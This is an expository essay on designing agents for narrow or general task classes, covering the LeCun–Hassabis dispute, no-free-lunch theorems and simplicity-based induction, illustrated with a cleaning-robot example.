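# Designing Agents for a Restricted Class of Tasks or for Tasks in General

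## Agents, task classes and the dispute over generality

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and earns a score that depends on the results. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that edit files on a computer are all agents. An agent's designer has to decide how wide a range of situations it should handle. Building in knowledge of where the agent will work leaves it less to learn, but that knowledge may be false elsewhere. An agent designed with fewer assumptions can cope with more situations but has to learn more for itself. Researchers have disagreed about this choice since the 1950s, and in December 2025 two of the best-known people in the field argued publicly about whether "general" intelligence exists.

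### A robot for one house, all houses or anything

A company could design a cleaning robot for one particular house with a known floor plan, for houses in general, or for any environment, including ones without floors.

The environment is whatever turns the agent's actions into new observations and rewards. For the robot, that means the rooms, the furniture, the cat, the dust, and also the sensor that weighs the dust and outputs a number. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the same arrangement as an exchange of signals in which the agent sends actions and receives perceptions. It adds a goal, which the agent needs some way of knowing. Building the goal in limits each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words requires an agent that already understands language. Sending a reward, a number that arrives with the observations, avoids both problems.

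A task is an environment together with a goal or reward, so the same house can be the environment for several tasks, such as vacuuming the carpets or finding a lost earring. A task class is the set of tasks that designers build an agent for, train it on or guarantee it can handle. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far.

Much of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s, a)$. The robot's state might include its position, its battery charge and the dust on every tile. If the family lets the dog in on Tuesdays, this state is not enough, because the same state and action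 lead to different results on different days. Adding the day of the week to the state fixes the problem but gives the robot more states to learn about.

Regret measures how well an agent is doing, given where it is. It is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for that environment. Over $T$ steps,

$$\text{Regret}_T = V^*_T - V^\pi_T,$$

where $V^*_T$ is the expected total reward of the best policy and $V^\pi_T$ that of the agent's own policy $\pi$.

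A toy example shows how the width of the task class affects regret. A house has ten rooms, and dust falls in the same one every night. A cleaning robot has enough battery for one room a night and earns one point for cleaning the dusty room. A robot designed for one house goes to room 3 every night because its designers knew the dust falls there. Its regret in that house is zero, but in a house where the dust falls in room 7 it loses a point every night, or 365 a year, and never improves. A robot designed for all ten possible houses tries the rooms in turn until it finds the dust, then returns to that room every night. It loses at most nine points, or 4.5 on average if every room is equally likely, and nothing after that. The wider design loses a few points in the first house but saves more the longer it runs in the others, so it seems the better choice.

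The trade-off gets worse as the class of tasks grows. With a thousand rooms, the robot can lose 999 points searching. If the dust can fall in a different room each night, by any rule at all, what the robot saw on earlier nights doesn't help it predict tomorrow's room unless its designers assume that some rules are more likely than others. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this by showing that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

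Such assumptions are called inductive bias, a term that more broadly covers whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. If a robot has found the kitchen dusty on three Mondays, its data fit "the kitchen is always dusty" and "the kitchen is dusty on Mondays" equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that deductive logic does not force any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not, so the preference has to come from somewhere else.

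Generalisation is performance on cases or tasks that the agent did not see in training, and width can help or harm it too. A learner that considers only a small set of explanations will probably do about as well on fresh data as on its training data. But it may do badly on both if the set holds nothing close to the truth, which statisticians call underfitting. A learner with a very large set can fit whatever it has seen and then fail on the next case, which is overfitting. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that theory offers a provable defence against either failure but apparently not against both at once. A small set that contains the truth would avoid both, but the designer has to know something about the problem to choose one.

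### Four places to put a restriction

"Narrow" and "general" can describe four different things about the same robot.

One is the guarantee, a proof that a policy's regret stays under some bound in every environment of a given class, as with the nine-point bound for the ten-room houses. The robot may do well in a house with two dusty rooms, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

A restriction can also be in the architecture, which determines what the agent can represent, or in the prior, which determines what it treats as likely before it has seen any evidence. A robot that stores its map as a flat grid has a hard restriction, because it cannot represent a staircase however long it trains. A robot whose prior gives staircases a probability of one in a million has a soft version of the same restriction. It can represent staircases and will accept that they exist after enough evidence, so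 the restriction only delays its learning.

Training tasks can also limit an agent's generality. Engineers might give the robot a large neural network that could in principle represent almost any building, but train it only in single-storey flats with wooden floors. The robot's training would not have prepared it for carpet, even though its design doesn't rule carpet out.

Finally, the company can restrict the conditions of use. It can sell the robot only for homes under 100 square metres, tell owners to shut the door to the stairs, or send a technician to set it up. This kind of restriction requires no change to the agent and is often the cheapest to impose, but it lasts only as long as people respect it.

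An agent can be broad in one of these places and narrow in another. The robot with the big network and the wooden floors has a wide architecture and narrow training. A learning algorithm with a proof that covers every MDP of up to a million states may be used in only one kitchen. Today's large AI models are also mixed. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the leading kinds of model are moving towards supporting universal forms of computation, but this describes their architecture, and what they can do after training on finite data is a separate matter. So "is this agent general?" has no single answer until someone specifies the place, and part of the quarrel of December 2025 comes from two people looking at different places.

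### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck at it" because humans lack the speed and memory to explore the large tree of possible moves that playing well requires.

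He makes the same case at more length in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation. He says that evolution gave humans what was useful for their survival, and that a thirty-dollar gadget beats them at chess. He also argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so a completely general intelligence can never exist. He objects to the word "general", but says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

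Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around its target distribution, the spread of problems it is learning to handle. But by generality he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He put this in terms of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has unlimited memory and can run any program. He holds that human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses) are approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was impressed that humans had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

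Legg and Hutter distilled dozens of informal definitions of intelligence into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They call the formal version "universal intelligence". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that it covers every environment that a Turing machine can compute, provided that the total reward stays bounded, and combines the agent's results across all of them into a single score. The paper describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuited to testing real agents directly. General intelligence in Hassabis's sense is instead about what an agent could eventually learn to do, so an agent might have it and still score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure.

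In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They accept the distinction but deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, finite memory, time and attention limit brains to a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. In their view, humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

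If the cleaning robot has fifty on-off sensors and decides only whether to vacuum, its sensors have $2^{50}$ possible readings, about a quadrillion. A complete rule assigns a yes or a no to each reading, so there are $2^{2^{50}}$ possible rules. Storing an arbitrary one takes $2^{50}$ bits, or about 140 terabytes. A robot with one gigabyte of memory can hold a fraction of these rules so small that, written as a decimal, it would have hundreds of trillions of zeros after the point.

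That arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of yeses and noes that no householder would want a robot to follow. LeCun himself remarks, in the conversation with Manyika, that by any measure of complexity almost everything counts as random. So we can't infer from the size of the sliver how much of what people care about lies inside it. Hassabis's examples are meant to show that a great deal does. Goldfeder and colleagues need examples of things that matter and lie outside it, and they offer echolocation, statistical inference in many dimensions, and chess at the level of a good program. They deny that even Magnus Carlsen plays well compared with such a program. The chess example is weaker than the other two, at least against Hassabis, since a person who plays worse than a machine has still learned to play.

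Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as the model of it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes defenders of the ordinary usage, who call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and say a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. They argue that people can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary, as they do with "tall". If they are right, Hassabis doesn't have to show that humans can learn everything. He only has to show that their range is far wider than a calculator's, which nobody in the dispute denies.

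### Possibility, efficiency and aim

With the word set aside, three questions remain, and the participants often answer one of them with an argument that belongs to another.

Hassabis says that a single system could learn any computable task, given unlimited time, memory and data. The limited memory of real systems is no objection, because the claim assumes unlimited memory. But even if the claim is true, it may not be worth much. Legg and Hutter remark that coping with a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work. For example, a robot that tried every possible cleaning program in order of length would pass a test of long-run success, provided none of its failed attempts did irreversible damage.

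A separate, long-standing question is what an agent with finite resources gives up by handling a wider range of tasks. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the principle that a machine can solve any problem it can state as a search, if it can also check a proposed answer. LeCun told Manyika that they had overlooked that the search is intractable most of the time. If the cleaning robot has to find the shortest route that visits twenty rooms and returns to its dock in the first, there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes. Good algorithms are far faster than checking every route, but no known method is fast on every possible layout. If the designers know that all the rooms open off one straight corridor, the robot can go to the far end and back without searching. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same argument about planning in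 general, that an agent with fewer environments and goals to deal with can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.

They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. That holds only if the tasks have nothing in common. A robot that learns to avoid chair legs in one house can avoid them in most others, and the same authors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. How much real tasks share has to be measured. Hassabis's concession about target distributions is also relevant. He and LeCun agree more about efficiency than their tone suggests, since both expect some specialisation, though neither gave a figure for how much.

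The answers to the other two questions don't settle what designers should aim at. Goldfeder and colleagues sort proposed goals for AI by whether the system must do tasks at once or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. They prefer specialists that adapt quickly to useful tasks. Someone could agree with them about efficiency and still want a generalist, because nobody can list the tasks in advance or because maintaining many specialists costs too much. Someone could also agree with Hassabis that a fully general learner is possible and have no reason to build one. Two companies that agree on all the theory can still need different machines if one cleans forty identical hotels and the other ships robots to unfamiliar homes.

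## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they prove

LeCun's case against general intelligence rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, results about learning and search that go back to the 1990s. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) points out that even people who think the theorems are unimportant in practice accept the proofs. The disagreement is about what a designer should conclude from them.

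### Counting the rules that fit

In supervised learning, a learner sees inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels. A function assigns one label to each input, so there are $k^n$ possible functions.

Now the learner sees the correct labels of $m$ inputs. Every function that agrees with them has $m$ entries fixed and $n-m$ free, so $k^{n-m}$ functions are left. For any unseen input and any label, fixing that entry leaves $n-m-1$ free, so exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the remaining functions give the input that label. This number is the same for every label, so although the data rule out many functions, the rest are split evenly among the possible labels of any unseen input.

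Ebtekar and colleagues consider a case with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, including about 15 quintillion for each possible value of $f(0)$.

Most people would guess $f(x)=x$, which makes $f(0)=0$. A rival is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

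with arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits the data just as well, but it makes $f(0)=9$.

The rival looks contrived, but $f(x)=x$ isn't a safer choice just because it belongs to a small class. A learner with fewer rules to choose from is less likely to overfit, and there are only 361 straight-line rules of the form $ax+b$, against 130,321 cubic ones. But the rival also belongs to a class of 361, the cubics that start with $x^3-4x^2$ and differ only in their last two coefficients. If the rival is the true function, a learner restricted to those cubics does well and one restricted to straight lines does badly. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the two situations are formally symmetric once we set our intuitions aside. A preference for low-degree polynomials would favor $f(x)=x$, but it would do very badly on a function that equals 0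 for $x$ up to 9 and equals 10 from there on, which most people would also call simple.

Standard statistical methods don't help unless someone builds in a preference for some functions over others. A Bayesian who begins with equal probability on all the functions still gives each value of $f(0)$ a probability of 1/19 after the three observations. An experimenter could instead randomly draw functions that fit the three observations and test each one on five further inputs. Finding one that passes would take about 2.5 million draws on average, and its values on the other eleven inputs would still be random.

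Averaged over all possible functions, every learner is right about unseen inputs equally often. The distribution of errors is also the same for every learner. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

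### Search and shuffled problems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search algorithm picks a point from a finite set, sees the value there, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick another. It might be looking for the cleaning schedule that leaves the least dust. Its score depends only on the sequence of values it finds, and going back to an old point doesn't count as a step. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of values after $m$ steps. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

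$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function $f$ from points to values. Each sequence of results turns up equally often for both algorithms. The reason is the same as before: whatever an algorithm has found so far, the functions that fit split evenly over the value at any untried point. So a hill climber, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring point, finds high values no faster on average than a hill descender that keeps moving to the worst.

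No agent needs to search every possible function, but in 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the no-free-lunch result also holds for much smaller sets of functions, and found the exact condition. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in the set among its points always gives a function in the set. All non-repeating search algorithms perform equally on average over a set, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

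If exactly one room of a four-room house is dusty, there are four possible houses. Shuffling the rooms of any of them gives one of the same four, so the set is closed under shuffling and no search order does better than any other across it. Adding a fifth house, with dust in rooms 1 and 2, breaks this closure, because shuffling its rooms can give a house with dust in rooms 1 and 3, which isn't in the set. Some search orders now do better than others, because rooms 1 and 2 are each dusty in two of the five houses and rooms 3 and 4 are each dusty in only one.

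*On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) shows that closed sets are rare. Of the roughly $10^{77}$ non-empty sets of functions that take three bits and return one, only 511 are closed, or about one in $10^{74}$. The share shrinks extremely fast as the number of points and values grows.

This count is a weaker objection to the theorem than it sounds, for a reason McDermott takes from Whitley and Watson. Any particular collection of problems, including the one we care about, is a vanishing share of all collections. Nobody picks problems by drawing a set at random, so the rarity of closed sets is little evidence about whether ours is closed.

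Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In real problems, some pairs of points usually count as close together and others don't. Suppose the values at neighbouring points never differ by the full range. Shuffling the values can put the highest next to the lowest, so a set of functions that all obey this rule can't be closed under shuffling. Many practical problems seem to obey it. If a robot runs its brush slightly faster, for example, the amount of dust it picks up probably won't jump from the minimum to the maximum.

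If the condition fails, some algorithms will differ on some measure of performance, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer." But this result alone doesn't show which algorithm is better or by how much.

### An agent with eight places to look

The same reasoning works for an agent that acts. Suppose it turns left or right at each of three forks and ends up at one of eight leaves of a tree. Only one leaf has a reward. After each attempt the agent goes back to the start. The task class contains eight environments, one for each place the reward could be.

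Until the agent succeeds, all it ever sees is an empty leaf. So a policy that never repeats a leaf is just a list of the eight leaves in some order. The reward is at the first leaf on the list in one environment, at the second in another, and so on, and the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+8}{8} = 4.5.$$

Every non-repeating policy averages the same 4.5 attempts. This number also follows from a general formula that Igel and Toussaint give in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If $n$ of $|X|$ points are good, finding a good one takes $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ attempts on average. With ten forks instead of three, the average would be 512.5.

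*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem covers only non-repeating algorithms. An agent that turns at random every time and forgets where it has been can revisit leaves, and it needs eight attempts on average. Giving it a memory, so that it tries the leaves in a random order without repeats, reduces that average by 3.5 attempts in each of the eight environments, so the improvement doesn't specialise the agent to any of them.

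A hint helps even more. Suppose the agent carries a lamp that goes out at its first wrong turn. After a failed attempt it knows which turn to change, and it has to guess each of the three turns only once. It needs one attempt plus one more for every wrong guess, which comes to 2.5 on average and never more than four. But the agent has to be right about what the lamp means. If we average over every possible way of wiring the lamp to the leaves, most of which have nothing to do with the reward, the lamp carries no information and the answer goes back to 4.5. (There is also a no-free-lunch theorem for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt.)

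### Equal on average, or beaten somewhere

All the results so far are about averages. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such theorems "measure-relative", because they depend on how much weight each situation gets, and calls no-free-lunch theorems that don't average over anything "absolute".

The standard absolute theorem, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is that for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, if the learner sees no more examples than half the number of possible inputs, then on some task its expected error rate is at least a quarter, while a learner suited to that task makes no errors. The first learner's failure is therefore due to its bias.

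Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows how to construct such failures. For any program that predicts the next bit in a stream of 0s and 1s, we can build a stream whose next bit is always the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. But the procedure for building the stream is itself a program, so another program can run it and predict the stream perfectly. Putnam added that we can always build a program that learns everything the first one could and this stream as well.

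In the oatmeal example, the old predictor always predicts "tasty", so its worst history is three bad breakfasts. The new predictor predicts "bad" until its first mistake, then copies the old one. It makes one more mistake than the old predictor in each of the four histories that start with a tasty breakfast, and the same number in the two that start with a bad breakfast and then a tasty one. It makes one fewer mistake when two bad breakfasts are followed by a tasty one, and three fewer when all three are bad. The four extra mistakes equal the four avoided, so the averages are equal, as the theorem requires.

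But one predictor can still be better than the other for some purposes. The new one never makes more than one extra mistake, however long the stream, and it can handle a stream on which the old one is wrong forever. Wolpert and Macready noted a similar possibility in search, where one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it only slightly on many. Their averages are the same, but a designer worried about large failures would clearly prefer the first.

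Belot calls results like Putnam's "better-but-no-best". For someone choosing between a narrow agent and a wide one, they're more encouraging than the averaged theorem, since we can widen what a learner can eventually learn without giving anything up. But a learner succeeds in these results if it gets everything right from some point on, no matter how late. Belot also shows that any single method learns only countably many streams in this sense and fails on uncountably many, so we could keep adding streams forever and still cover only a negligible part of what is possible.

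### Why past tasks don't settle the next one

A designer might answer that experience shows which biases work, so if smooth rules have fitted the last thousand problems, they will probably fit the next one.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument applies here too. Suppose the tasks are numbered and, to favor the learner, that it is shown the whole function behind each task once the task ends. Working out which function belongs to task 1,001 is then a prediction problem, with task numbers as inputs and entire functions as labels. After any number of finished tasks, each possible next function appears equally often among the sequences of functions that fit the record. In the 19-value setting there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ possible functions. A designer who has seen $f(x)=x$ in a thousand tasks in a row has, by this count alone, no reason to expect it in the next one.

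The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 values. Each day they all receive one input, and only those whose function returns the same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. But if the population started as an even mix of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection can strengthen a bias already in the population, but it can't create one from an even mix.

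The theorem rules out using past tasks as the only justification. Past tasks become useful if a designer assumes that future tasks come from the same source, but past tasks can't prove that assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues think the starting bias should favour short programs.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the same reasoning to a method that almost every data scientist uses. Cross-validation compares several learning algorithms by training each on part of the data and testing it on the rest, then picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation makes the same comparison but picks the one with the most errors. Since the candidates are fixed in advance, each procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so by the averaged theorem anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, when wins and losses are weighted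 by their size. Wolpert expects people to keep using cross-validation, but he argues that they trust it because of some assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

### From some bias to a narrow class

Many researchers have taken the theorems as advice to specialise. Wolpert and Macready encourage this up to a point. They show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is used on, and they argue that structure in the problems can't justify a choice of algorithm unless the designer knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. This doesn't mean that the class of problems has to be small.

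Whether a designer can exploit anything about a task class depends on how its tasks are related, and the number of tasks is a poor guide to that. The tree with eight leaves is a very narrow task class, yet the theorem applies to it in full. Removing just $f(x)=x$ from the set of all functions in the 19-value example leaves about $2 \times 10^{24}$ functions. This set isn't closed under permutation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but knowing that one function is missing gives a designer almost no advantage.

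If an algorithm beats random search on one set of problems, it must do worse than random search on average over the rest. McDermott suggests dividing functions into three sorts: those whose structure helps a search, those whose structure misleads it, and those with practically no structure, which vastly outnumber the others. A general-purpose algorithm can do well on all the helpful functions and do worse than random search only on the misleading ones. In that case it is already specialised enough, and the theorems don't guarantee any gain from narrowing it to a particular industry or type of problem. McDermott acknowledges assuming that nobody wants to solve the problems on which the algorithm does badly. The theorems don't establish, for example, whether a robot built to handle all houses would do badly in houses people live in or in houses that don't exist.

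LeCun's conclusion that a learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently is fair if "small" means small compared with the number of possible functions. But it supports building narrow agents only with a further premise about how the tasks people want done are distributed among those functions, and the theorems don't provide one.

### What the uniform average assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and question the average itself. Giving every function equal weight is an assumption, even if it looks neutral, because it treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, however many examples have come before. They call this an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, so it's not surprising that all learners are equally good under it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) agrees that no real machine-learning problem is like that. If nearby inputs tend to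 have similar labels, for instance, the labels are no longer independent and the proof no longer applies. The paper warns that this similarity helps with cases among those already seen but does not guarantee success far outside them.

Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not believe that the world is uniform. The algorithms also perform equally if we average over all possible ways of weighting problems, instead of over the problems themselves. So anyone who says the real world is not uniform still has to show that it departs from uniformity in a way that suits their algorithm.

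Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging evenly over weightings makes the same assumption one level up, and that it is up to Wolpert to justify it. They also doubt that it makes sense to talk about the probability of a whole learning situation. I think their objection holds against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, because that claim needs the even weights. They accept the absolute theorem that no learner working from data alone succeeds wherever some other learner does, and that theorem needs no weights.

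### Learners that take a model as an input

Their other objection concerns the phrase "from data alone". Many standard learning methods also require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of candidate rules or a prior over them. In empirical risk minimisation, for example, the user supplies the data and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules, and the method returns the rule in $\mathcal{F}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. The user introduces the bias each time by choosing $\mathcal{F}$, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method itself is biased.

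We can ask whether the method makes good use of the class it gets, and here there is a proof. If the class is finite and the $n$ examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

With 361 candidate rules and 1,000 examples, that is about 5.4 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the worst rule in the class at the same rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for cross-validation, whose error approaches that of the best candidate algorithm, while the error of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst. This gives a reason to prefer the usual methods, relative to whatever model the user supplied.

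Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type hold the true function fixed and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a practitioner has one data set and doesn't know the function. He also objects that they count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, in practice, including or excluding those errors often gives nearly the same result. Wolpert's first objection is part of a much older dispute between Bayesian statisticians and their opponents.

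Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge limits to the guarantee. If every rule in the class is bad, the method will find a bad rule. The user therefore has to justify the class, and perhaps justify that justification, until the question becomes Hume's problem of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. They also concede that in deep learning it's hard to separate the method from the model. This matters because most current AI systems are neural networks, which aren't given an explicit list of rules to choose from.

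A designer can use regularisation to penalise some rules instead of excluding them, but this still requires a bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the guarantees for regularisation cover a more general kind of model that must still be restrictive, and that regularisation has its own no-free-lunch theorem.

So a designer has to bring some bias, and the theorems don't specify how narrow it must be. The bound above does show how much more data a wider class of rules needs. With 1,000 examples, going from the 361 straight-line rules to all 130,321 cubics raises the bound from 5.4 to 7.7 points, and 2,000 examples bring it back to 5.4. In general, squaring the number of candidate rules takes twice as much data to keep the bound the same. Whether the larger class is worth the extra data depends on how likely it is to contain a better rule, and the designer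 has to know something about the tasks to judge that.

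## Whether a preference for simplicity can serve every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but they don't rule out using the same bias for every problem. Defenders of general learners usually propose a preference for simple explanations. They argue that nearly all the problems people care about have some simple structure, so one learner with this preference could handle handwriting, weather and dust. This requires a definition of "simple" that, unlike low polynomial degree, isn't tied to one kind of problem.

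### Shorter programs get more weight

The usual definition is Kolmogorov complexity. Choose a programming language $U$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, contrast it with a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe. Most strings are like the coin tosses. Because there are so few short programs, at most one in 512 strings of any given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems is therefore almost entirely over patternless data.

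In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, used the idea to make predictions. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length and adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the data:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. $M(x)$ is roughly the chance that a computer's output would begin with $x$ if we chose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. To predict the next bit, we compare $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$.

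Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives two short programs that fit. One prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then ones forever. If they take 10 and 18 bits in some compact language, and we ignore all other programs, their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-18}$, a ratio of 256 to 1. The predicted probability of another zero is therefore 256/257, or 99.6%. If the next symbol is a zero, the second program is ruled out. Solomonoff prediction does the same with infinitely many programs.

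### Few mistakes on anything with a short program

Suppose that the shortest program for an endless sequence has 100 bits. $M$ assigns every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, because that program alone contributes that much. A predictor that always guesses the bit that is more likely under $M$ is wrong only if $M$ gave the true bit a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that $M$ assigns to the sequence so far. Since that probability never falls below $2^{-100}$, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes over the whole sequence.

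*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a related bound for any weighted mixture of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong symbols add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the whole future. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 69. Rathmanner and Hutter also prove a version for random sources, in which the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

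A narrow class still has an advantage. If a designer knows the sequence is one of eight, each can be given a weight of 1/8, and by the halving argument the predictor then makes at most three mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth, since unnecessary hypotheses take weight from relevant ones. But they think universal induction needs a very large class, because it can't rule out any thinkable hypothesis.

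Even that class is limited, because the guarantee covers only data that a program could generate or whose probabilities a program could compute. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that expecting only such data is itself an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate.

The bound also does not show when the mistakes will occur. This matters in classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and then must label the rest without further feedback. Lattimore and Hutter first prove that if problems are drawn according to Solomonoff's prior, some algorithm beats chance when the number of inputs is large enough, though perhaps only slightly. They call this result extremely weak.

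Their main theorem is about a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training examples. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, the learner sees the labels of a small fraction $\theta$ of them, and the set of inputs is itself simple. For large $n$, its error rate on the rest is at most about

$$\frac{2K(f)}{n\theta},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the true labelling once the inputs are known. With a million inputs, 10,000 labelled examples and a 100-bit rule, that is 2%. The full formula also contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter expect to be around 100 to 500. At the top of that range the guarantee weakens to about 9%.

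The training examples have to be well spread, too. Take the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight sees only the label 0, so it will probably choose the rule "always 0" and get all the others wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (With so few strings the choice of language could upset this, but Lattimore and Hutter expect the problem to disappear for natural languages above about a thousand.)

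### Whether real data and neural networks are simple

These guarantees are useful only if real problems have short descriptions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. An ordinary compression program, bzip2, reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data at random, it compressed only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from patterns in the original order.

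They also used neural networks to compress labels. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can then store the true labels in few bits if the network usually gives them high probabilities. The total size has to include the compressed network. On most of the tables of data they tried, this total was much smaller than the labels stored directly. They had balanced the classes, so a network couldn't achieve this by always predicting the most common label. Image networks achieved the same result for the labels of two standard image datasets.

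To see whether one bias works across fields, Goldblum and colleagues gave tables to a network designed for vision. The tables covered problems such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. The researchers turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each feature. The network's design favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, and in these images neighbours had no special relation. It performed well anyway. If a trained network compresses to $K$ bits, its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

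$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, this is 8.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The limits calculated in this way nearly matched the errors that the researchers measured, which they take as evidence that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the network's success on tables. That is good evidence that a specialised design can work far from its field. Whether a method designed for tables would work better is a separate matter.

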